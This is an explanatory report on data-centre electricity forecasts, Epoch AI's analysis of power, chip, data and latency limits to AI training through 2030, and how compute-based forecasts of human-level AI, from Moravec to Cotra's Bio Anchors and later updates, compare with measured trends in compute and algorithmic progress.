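*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), a paper in Science led by Eric Masanet, explains why such numbers were too high. Analysts had extrapolated from growing demand for data services and overlooked simultaneous efficiency gains. According to Axios' *Study* (2020), Masanet's team found that data-centre energy use rose only 6% from 2010 to 2018, to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours), while the computing done in data centres grew by 550%. Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) gives a similar increase, more than sixfold, in the number of program instances running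 on the world's servers. Energy use per unit of computing therefore fell by about 84% in eight years, or 20% a year.

Efficiency gains had nearly offset rising demand until demand from AI began to outgrow them. In December 2024 Berkeley Lab estimated that the load from American data centres had tripled in a decade and would double or triple again by 2028. A forecast that extended the flat trend of the 2010s would have underestimated electricity use in the 2020s as badly as Huber and Mills overestimated it for the 2000s.

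Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) give the newest official American figures in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, also from Berkeley. They multiply the number of servers that manufacturers ship by the power each one draws, which is close to the method Koomey recommended. Data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity. The central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Reaching the central figure would require growth of about 22% a year. Data centres would account for a third of the growth in American electricity demand over those six years.

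The largest uncertainty is how hard AI servers work when they answer users' requests. Assuming that those servers are more active and draw more power when idle adds more than 20% to the 2030 total. The new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the range the same researchers gave in their 2024 report, mostly because manufacturers had shipped fewer graphics chips than the earlier data showed. The new forecast for 2028, 464 TWh, is near the middle of the old range.

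Smith and colleagues estimated how much electricity the planned machines would use if chip supply and grid connections did not limit them. The International Energy Agency does allow for bottlenecks, and its projections have been more cautious and so far accurate. Its 2025 report *Energy demand from AI* projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of global electricity use. The agency's 2026 update puts their consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% on the year before, in line with the earlier projection, and still projects about 950 TWh for 2030.

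The IEA also finds that the energy needed for a given kind of AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. However, people have moved to tasks such as generating video and running AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Lovins and Mills argued in 1999 about the same question of whether efficiency would keep up with growing use. It did in the 2010s but has not in the 2020s.

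### Epoch AI's study of the limits to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examines whether the compute used to train the largest AI models could keep growing at 4x a year until 2030. At that rate the largest training run would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. The paper considers four possible limits separately. For each one, the researchers estimated how much of the input would exist by 2030 and what share one developer could obtain, then converted that into the largest possible training run. They sampled the uncertain quantities many times from probability distributions, correlating some of them because, for example, a world that invests heavily in chips probably also invests in power.

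The table gives the ranges they found. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Limit | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
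| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100s, and each needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. The researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, from 5,000 times Meta's to about 200 times, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

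In its 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", Epoch AI expected the power capacity of American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with about 30 available for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single training run, which gives 8 gigawatts. That is only slightly more than the 6 gigawatts the run was expected to need, so Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit developers hit. It also thought power was one of the easier limits to raise, because a gas plant takes under two years to build and supplying the electricity would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips. However, new transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait to connect a new power plant to the grid had reached five.

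The 80% share may be too high. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later estimated that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. At a one-third share, the same company would have only about 3.3 gigawatts for a single run. If compute otherwise grows 4x a year, this 1.8-fold shortfall would delay a run of the planned size by about five months.

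Chips were the second limit. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and the researchers' median estimate was that 100 million would be available for training. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and the specialised process that joins it to processors, not the silicon itself, because AI chips used only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The researchers expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100%.

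Latency, the fourth limit, is the minimum time that signals take to pass through a model and between chips. Models train on batches of data, and each batch must finish before the next one starts. Larger models have more layers and train on more data, so eventually even a nine-month training run would be too short for all the batches. The researchers found this limit at least 15 times beyond the trend for 2030.

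The study assesses feasibility. It explicitly excludes forecasts of investment, so it does not predict that anyone will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a cluster would cost.

### Running out of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that language models will use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if current trends continue. They added that developers might get around the shortage with model-generated text, data from other fields, or methods that learn more from the same text.

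Epoch AI's numbers show how the forecast works. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web holds about 500 trillion once duplicates are removed. The most efficient way to train a model increases its size in proportion to its data, so the compute grows with the square of the data:

training compute = 0.3 × (number of tokens)²

A 30-fold increase in data therefore allows a 900-fold increase in compute, to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If compute grows 4x a year, developers would reach that limit around 2029. Because compute grows so quickly, the size of the web has fairly little effect on the date. If the true stock were 3,000 trillion tokens, six times the estimate, the limit would come less than three years later.

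The researchers regarded data as the most uncertain of the four limits, and its range in the table covers more than three orders of magnitude. They estimated that images and video could add about 400 trillion tokens, but nobody knows how much these would help a model to reason. Text generated by models might remove the data limit, at roughly twice the compute, but the researchers left it out of the main estimate because it was unproven.

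It is too early to judge the forecast because its window has only just opened. Developers have begun to rely less on human text, since reasoning models also learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Expecting progress to stop when the text runs out assumes that the method will not change, the same assumption that made Rivest's forecast wrong.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, makes a pessimistic forecast that can be checked later. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that natural text will run out around the same time. The essay also predicts that if training on reasoning problems does not produce new and general abilities, repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT appeared would take another 20 to 25 years.

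### Chips, money and power in late 2026

Epoch AI's forecast for chips is on track so far. Epoch AI expected the number of chips to grow 30% to 100% a year and each chip to improve 44% a year, which together imply that the computing power sold should grow by 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that it has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Analysts had expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

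Most leading developers do not publish the compute behind their models, so the sizes of the largest training runs are estimates. Epoch AI estimates on its dashboard that they have grown 5x a year since 2020, faster than the 4x that the 2024 study assumed. At those rates, the largest runs would grow from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 to 1 to 2 × 10^27 by late 2026. But training compute cannot grow 4x or 5x a year indefinitely while chip sales grow 2.5x. Developers can make up the difference for a while by training for longer or using a larger share of the world's chips, but they cannot keep increasing either for many years.

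Investment has grown much faster than the study had to assume. The IEA finds that capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five of these companies now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

Another four years of 75% growth would raise annual spending from about $700 billion to $6.6 trillion, more than a tenth of the roughly $60 trillion that Epoch AI estimates the world pays its workers each year. Companies might justify that spending if AI could do a large part of the world's work. Otherwise, investors would stop funding it long before it reached that level. According to the IEA, data-centre investment is already too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so its growth depends on what investors expect. *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up to the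 original study, also lists investor sentiment among the most credible causes of a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

Shortages have appeared where the 2024 study expected them. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that developed over the winter of 2025–26 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and developers who can't get a grid connection are planning to generate their own power from gas on site. Satellite images suggest that only about a fifth of these American projects have started clearing land or building. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant must also install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, so generating power on site may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

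Even so, the power supply has grown at least as quickly as Epoch AI projected. Its central case implied that US AI data-centre capacity would grow by 47% a year. Worldwide, the electricity used by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the capacity of the most advanced ones more than tripled in 18 months. The IEA concludes that the shortages have made the fastest near-term growth less likely, but it has left its central forecast for 2030 almost unchanged.

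Public opposition to data centres is harder to measure than electricity supply. The IEA finds that communities are pushing back against data-centre projects, mainly over electricity prices and the environment, and that surveys increasingly show people worried about AI's effect on jobs and society. Local resistance can delay a project, though developers can move to another county and the number of chips on sale stays the same. The 2024 study considered political delays to power plants and transmission lines but not opposition to the data centres themselves.

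## Forecasting human-level AI from computing power, 1976 to 2026

Grace (2015) listed the estimates needed to calculate a date for human-level AI from hardware: the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do the work of a human brain, and how much anyone is likely to pay for it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, made a version of this calculation in the 1970s.

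### Moravec's estimates of the brain

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that AI researchers had far too little computing power. He had estimated the switching operations in the brain, compared them with the switching in computer circuits, and arrived at roughly 10^12 operations a second. The computers that AI researchers used were a million times slower, at about 10^6. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that others thought his number "horribly pessimistic".

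Moravec took his price trend from a chart he had drawn in 1974. The cost of a transistor had fallen 100-fold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. At that rate, a researcher with a fixed budget would close the gap in 30 years, by about 2006. He wanted to go faster by connecting a million of the new single-chip computers in an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. In another essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), he put the time needed at ten years.

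Nobody funded the crash programme Moravec described, but by 1998 the best experimental supercomputers could do a few trillion operations a second. The hardware had arrived roughly a decade after his date for a crash programme and a decade before the price trend alone would have delivered it, yet nobody had built a human-level machine with it.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. A billion times the power of a 1976 research computer is about 10^15 operations a second, which one Nvidia H100 chip now roughly provides. Researchers did need different ideas to use that power well, since today's models learn from data instead of following rules that people wrote. The note also suggests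 that the computers of 1976 could reach human level with good enough programs. Nobody has tested that, but the chess program that matches Kasparov on a 1994 PC makes it more plausible.

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he used 10^13 operations a second and expected machines with human-level intelligence by 2028. He expected a supercomputer with enough power by 2010, which some later accounts give as his date for human-level intelligence.

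He explained the last estimate in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second. This method is better than counting switches because it compares the brain with a program that does the same job. It still assumes that the rest of the brain works as efficiently as the retina, and that programmers could match it as well as they match the retina.

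The table compares Moravec's hardware forecasts with machines that reached the required speed. The recent machines' speeds are for arithmetic steps, which are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec used.

| Made | Speed needed (operations a second) | Forecast for the hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1978 | 10^12 | Ten years, with a crash programme | Supercomputers had passed it by 1998 |
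| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million machine before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $5 million in 2003 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 machine by 2030 | Sony's PlayStation 5 reached it in 2020, for $500 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Cheap machines in the 2020s | Nvidia sold a $2,000 graphics card that reached it in 2025 |

Moravec's 1988 and 1998 hardware forecasts were good, and if anything slightly slow. The problem was his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI, which he raised 100-fold in 22 years. By his own price trend, that increase pushes the forecast date back by a decade.

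Moravec attributed the slow progress of AI to researchers having used hardware gains to get cheaper computers instead of faster ones, which kept their machines near a million instructions a second for some 35 years. He pointed out that good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached ten million instructions a second, and that programs that could learn new typefaces followed at 100 million. This supports a link between computing power and progress, but gives little indication of how much computing power human-level AI would need.

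### The anchors in Cotra's 2020 report

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. Her forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, was for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, introduces the forecast.

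Moravec had asked how fast a computer must be to run something like a brain. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system, measured as a total in FLOP rather than a speed. No one knew the answer, so she used six rough guesses from biology, called anchors.

| Anchor | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does while growing up |
| Evolution | The computation done by all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history |
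| Genome | Training a network whose adjustable values hold about as much information as human DNA |
| Short, medium and long horizon | Training a brain-sized network to handle tasks lasting seconds, hours to weeks, or years |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work out. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP a second, then 30 years, or about a billion seconds, comes to 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor is over 10^40 FLOP, almost all of it from nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber other animals. The horizon anchors lie between the two. They assume that a model needs far more training to learn year-long projects than to learn one-second tasks.

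Cotra also estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were worse than the brain's by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. She based this partly on comparisons of human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning and would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If he is right, her starting point for all later algorithmic progress was close to a guess.

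She weighted each anchor and combined them into one probability distribution. It implied that reaching the goal would take roughly twelve orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

The anchors affected the forecast less than the trends did, though they attracted the most ridicule. At the growth rate Cotra expected, a tenfold error in the computing requirement moves the date by less than two years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, adds that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date.

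### Her trends in spending, price and algorithms

Cotra expected developers to spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and to double that about every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. By her estimates, spending would reach that limit around 2040, after which it could grow only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years.

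She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, an efficiency gain of about 1.3x a year. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who trained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning. The best 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

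She then slowed that rate for two reasons. Researchers could aim directly at a narrow image test but not at a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Both reasons were sensible, and she warned that some readers would want to make the rate faster instead.

With these inputs, the chance that enough compute would exist was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050.

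### What the wrong growth rate did to the date

In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI data to compare the forecasts with measured trends, and Astral Codex Ten applied his comparison to Cotra's forecast. Her spending and price trends were close to the measured ones. However, she left out the length of training runs, which grew, and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 3x a year as measured by the drop in compute that language models need to reach a fixed score. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7x a year, not the 3.6x she had expected.

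The threshold formula gives the effect on a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The rows that correct one input at a time show the effect of each of the two errors separately.

| Growth rates used | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8x | 3x | 8.3x | 13 |
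| Both corrected | 3.6x | 3x | 10.7x | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the date for reaching the goal moves from about 2042 to about 2032. The rate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for most of the change. If Cotra had kept the rate of 1.7x a year from the image networks, the formula would have given 18 years instead of 22. That would still have been too slow, because AlexNet's test was easy by 2019, and measured rates of algorithmic progress differ by up to a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

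Her median was later than 2042 because of the spending ceiling. After about 2040, effective compute in her model grows by less than 2x a year, so any remaining gap takes a long time to close. Slow algorithmic progress pushed much of the probability past that point.

Newer data make the error larger. With training compute growing 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 3x, closing the same gap takes about ten years. Forethought, a research group that studies how AI progress might accelerate, also uses a figure of about 10x a year for recent growth in effective compute.

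Cotra forecast the growth rate of spending more accurately than its level. Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at about $400 million. Her $1 billion forecast was 2.5 times too high, though her conservative figure was $300 million and she thought the company behind the most expensive run would probably keep it private. In 2022 she raised her estimate of how much compute a dollar would buy in 2025 nearly tenfold, because newer chips were two to three times better than the one she had used, and large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price and kept their chips busier. At 3.6x a year, the whole revision equals less than two years of growth. That August she moved her median forecast to 2040.

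None of this tests the forecast itself. Astral Codex Ten calls the 2050s implausible because most forecasters now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but that only compares one forecast with others. The gap of twelve orders of magnitude may be wrong too, because people disagree about what would count as human-level AI and no one can yet say that transformative AI has arrived. Moravec found that the hardware he had called for was not enough when it became available.

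### Davidson's model and Crox's update

In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that extended Cotra's, mainly by letting AI speed up its own development. In his model, once AI can do part of the research, software and chips improve faster, and investors who see results put in more money.

Davidson's requirement was higher than Cotra's. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his median for human-level AI was 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, thirteen orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Under the standard settings, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year at first, and at that rate thirteen orders of magnitude would take 33 years. The feedback shortened that considerably, and the median date was 2043. He also gave a 30% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of AI research to all of it in under three years.

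Crox's 2025 update changed two inputs to Davidson's model, though summaries often mention only the growth rates. Replacing Davidson's rates with measured ones raised growth in effective compute to about 12x a year and moved full automation of the economy from 2040, in the version he started from, to late 2034. He also lowered the compute required from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, because he thought the best models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and a range of scenarios, he settled on about 2030.

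The threshold formula shows why the second change matters so much. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 stood at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. At 12x a year, reaching 10^36 takes more than eight years and reaching 2 × 10^32 about five, without counting any help from AI. The growth rates are measured, but the 2.5% is a judgement that Crox found hard to ground in data, and he tried values from 1% to 10%.

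Epoch AI had built a simpler model in 2023, without the feedback, and got a median of 2029 with an 80% range of 2025 to 2084. Like Cotra, it estimated algorithmic progress from image recognition, but it used a newer study that found a rate of about 2.5x a year. It set the compute requirement by extrapolating how many words a judge would have to read before telling an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI did not offer the result as its overall view. Still, it showed that with better estimates of the trends, the same kind of model could give a date two decades earlier than Bio Anchors had three years before.

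### Objections to Bio Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. He compared it to building an airliner, which no amount of material would have made possible before people understood flight. He also placed Cotra in a long line of forecasters who had derived a date from biology, and cited "Platt's law", the joke that AI is always thirty years away, which matched Cotra's date of 2050. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a defence of the report, answers that the earlier forecasts differ too much from Cotra's to count against it, and that the report was more a tool for thinking about dates than a full prediction.

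No such paradigm has appeared so far. The largest change since 2020 came in 2024, when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, so the compute used to answer each question began to matter as well as the compute used in training. Cotra's model had no term for the compute used to answer questions. Astral Codex Ten judges the change too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind, which seems fair, since progress stayed measurable on the same scales.

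Yudkowsky also argued that the date should be earlier than Cotra's even if deep learning turned out to be slow, because researchers would then look for something better and probably find it before 2050. Current opinion has moved toward earlier dates because deep learning has been fast. He gave no date, so he can get credit only for saying that Cotra's was too late. His doubts about the anchors can't be settled until someone builds the AI they are meant to predict.

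The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report looked complicated but rested on one or two numbers. Nostalgebraist thought the important one was Moore's law, since almost any requirement will be met eventually if chips keep improving forever. That now looks wrong, because most forecasters expect the requirement to be met, if at all, before Moore's law has much time to matter. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that Cotra had spent little time on algorithmic progress and had relied on one paper about image classifiers. The table above shows that the forecast's error came from its estimate of algorithmic progress.

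Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra gave a probability distribution for the compute required but used single fixed values for the trends in price and algorithms. He also guessed, with two more years of data than she had, that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He was right on both points. If Cotra had allowed for algorithms improving at anywhere between 1.3x and 3x a year, the time to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would have ranged from 22 years down to 13, and she would have given more than 8% probability to a date by 2030. Readers could change the numbers in her online spreadsheet, but few would have known which one to change.

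### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasts over shorter periods can already be scored. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests. Several of its questions matched inputs to Bio Anchors. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the tournament's answers with those inputs.

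| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date implied | 2050 | about 2090 |

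The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, partly because the question concerned image recognition and they made no adjustment for harder tasks. Their forecast was still too slow, since doubling efficiency every 1.6 years is an improvement of only about 1.5x a year. Their spending forecast was much less accurate. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 already cost $61 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was under way, so it had probably exceeded the forecast for the end of 2024 before the forecasters finished making it. They could not have known, because OpenAI kept the model secret until March 2023.

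The superforecasters also made a more ordinary mistake about prices. They expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024, but by mid-2023 the estimate Hadshar used was already outside their 90% range. Some teams had worked from old prices, so they forecast future costs above current ones.

The superforecasters did not believe the 2090 date implied by their own inputs to Cotra's model. In a survey afterwards, their median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model with those inputs gave about 35%. The survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. They put the chance of such a year by 2100 at 3%, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070. They had won contests on questions a few months or years ahead, but were evidently less careful about questions several decades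 ahead.

### One-year forecasts of AI

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI scored the results in early 2026. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
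|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
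| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on tests with a clear trend. On Cybench, some didn't extend the trend because they thought the test was hard, and others thought companies would hide high scores that might alarm regulators. OpenAI also raised its own rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, though the forecasters had given this only a 30% chance.

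Their largest miss was revenue, which they forecast at about half the true figure. They started from OpenAI's August 2024 revenue, which was out of date, but tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8x in the year, and at that rate a forecast of half the true figure is only about five months behind.

Cotra came third out of the 421. Her difficulty in 2020 had come more from one badly supported trend than from poor judgement, and by 2025 she had better trends to extend. The survey is less useful for the long-range question, because people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on that year's forecasts as people who expected them later.

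AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made bolder predictions. It described month by month how AI companies would automate first programming and then AI research, ending in machines far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative ones had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about compute, which the group considered a weaker indicator of AI's abilities.

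Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 held up. AI agents appeared as personal assistants that few people used, while programming agents spread quickly. The group was wrong about the race between companies, in which it had imagined a leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It later estimated that the leading American companies were no more than two months apart.

The scenario's year of rapid takeoff, 2027, begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals lengthen to 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group gave a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

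The predictions for 2026 are harder to check. In the scenario, AI assistants help the leading company improve its algorithms 50% faster by early 2026, but nobody outside a company can see how fast its research would have gone without them. The group wrote in early 2026 that even at the end of the year it would probably be hard to be confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

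## Algorithmic progress in AI and its dependence on compute, 2012 to 2026

The date Cotra forecast was too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by 1.3x a year, when the measured rate was about 3x. But published estimates of that rate now range from about 2x to 60x a year, and experiments suggest that much of the gain appears only when developers also use more compute.

### How researchers measure the rate

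The standard method is to fix a result and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over the years, as Hernandez and Brown did for image recognition. For language models, researchers often fix the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the 3x figure, estimated that the compute needed fell 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

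Researchers infer the rate of algorithmic progress from models that developers released for other reasons, because nobody retrains the same model every year to measure it. They have to know each model's compute, which companies often keep secret, and they need a theory of how compute and algorithms combine. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, has since written for Epoch AI that it treated all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given date, which is false. If developers with better algorithms also use more compute, the method can attribute the effect of algorithms to compute, or the reverse. Ho accepts that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

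Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two effects. They put 1,324 test scores from 179 models onto a single scale of capability and assumed that:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

*k* measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in a generation share one recipe but differ in size, so the differences between them should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the best models of each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year. This rate depends heavily on *k*, which was 0.20 for the Llama 2 models and 0.12 for the Llama 3.1 models, giving rates of 4x and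 20x.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of capability, it fits a trend line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

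Epoch AI considers lines like these very noisy, because each rests on a handful of models. One of MIRI's lines falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with around a fifth of the compute. That difference between two companies' methods is no guide to a year of progress. If it were repeated every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million.

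MIRI's estimate also concerns catch-up, or how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps a follower match the leader with less compute, but it can't extend the leader's capabilities.

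| Estimate | Result held fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7x | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 tests | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Test scores, catch-up only | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI | Capability, counting all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

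*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score has fallen 5x to 10x a year, with algorithms contributing about 3x. This 3x is similar to the figure for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, attributes it mostly to distillation, in which large models teach small ones, so the small models improve as the large ones do. That is a different process from finding ways to train models with less compute.

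### How much of the gain is better data

The language model DeepSeek-V3 was released almost six years after GPT-2. If software had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but both models are Transformers and their designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for much of the difference. Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) had already objected to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress".

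Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the effect of moving from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the effect of moving from a 2019 dataset to a 2025 one. The older dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer one draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the text that most improves a model. Patel and Han write that, on a naive reading of the result, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering.

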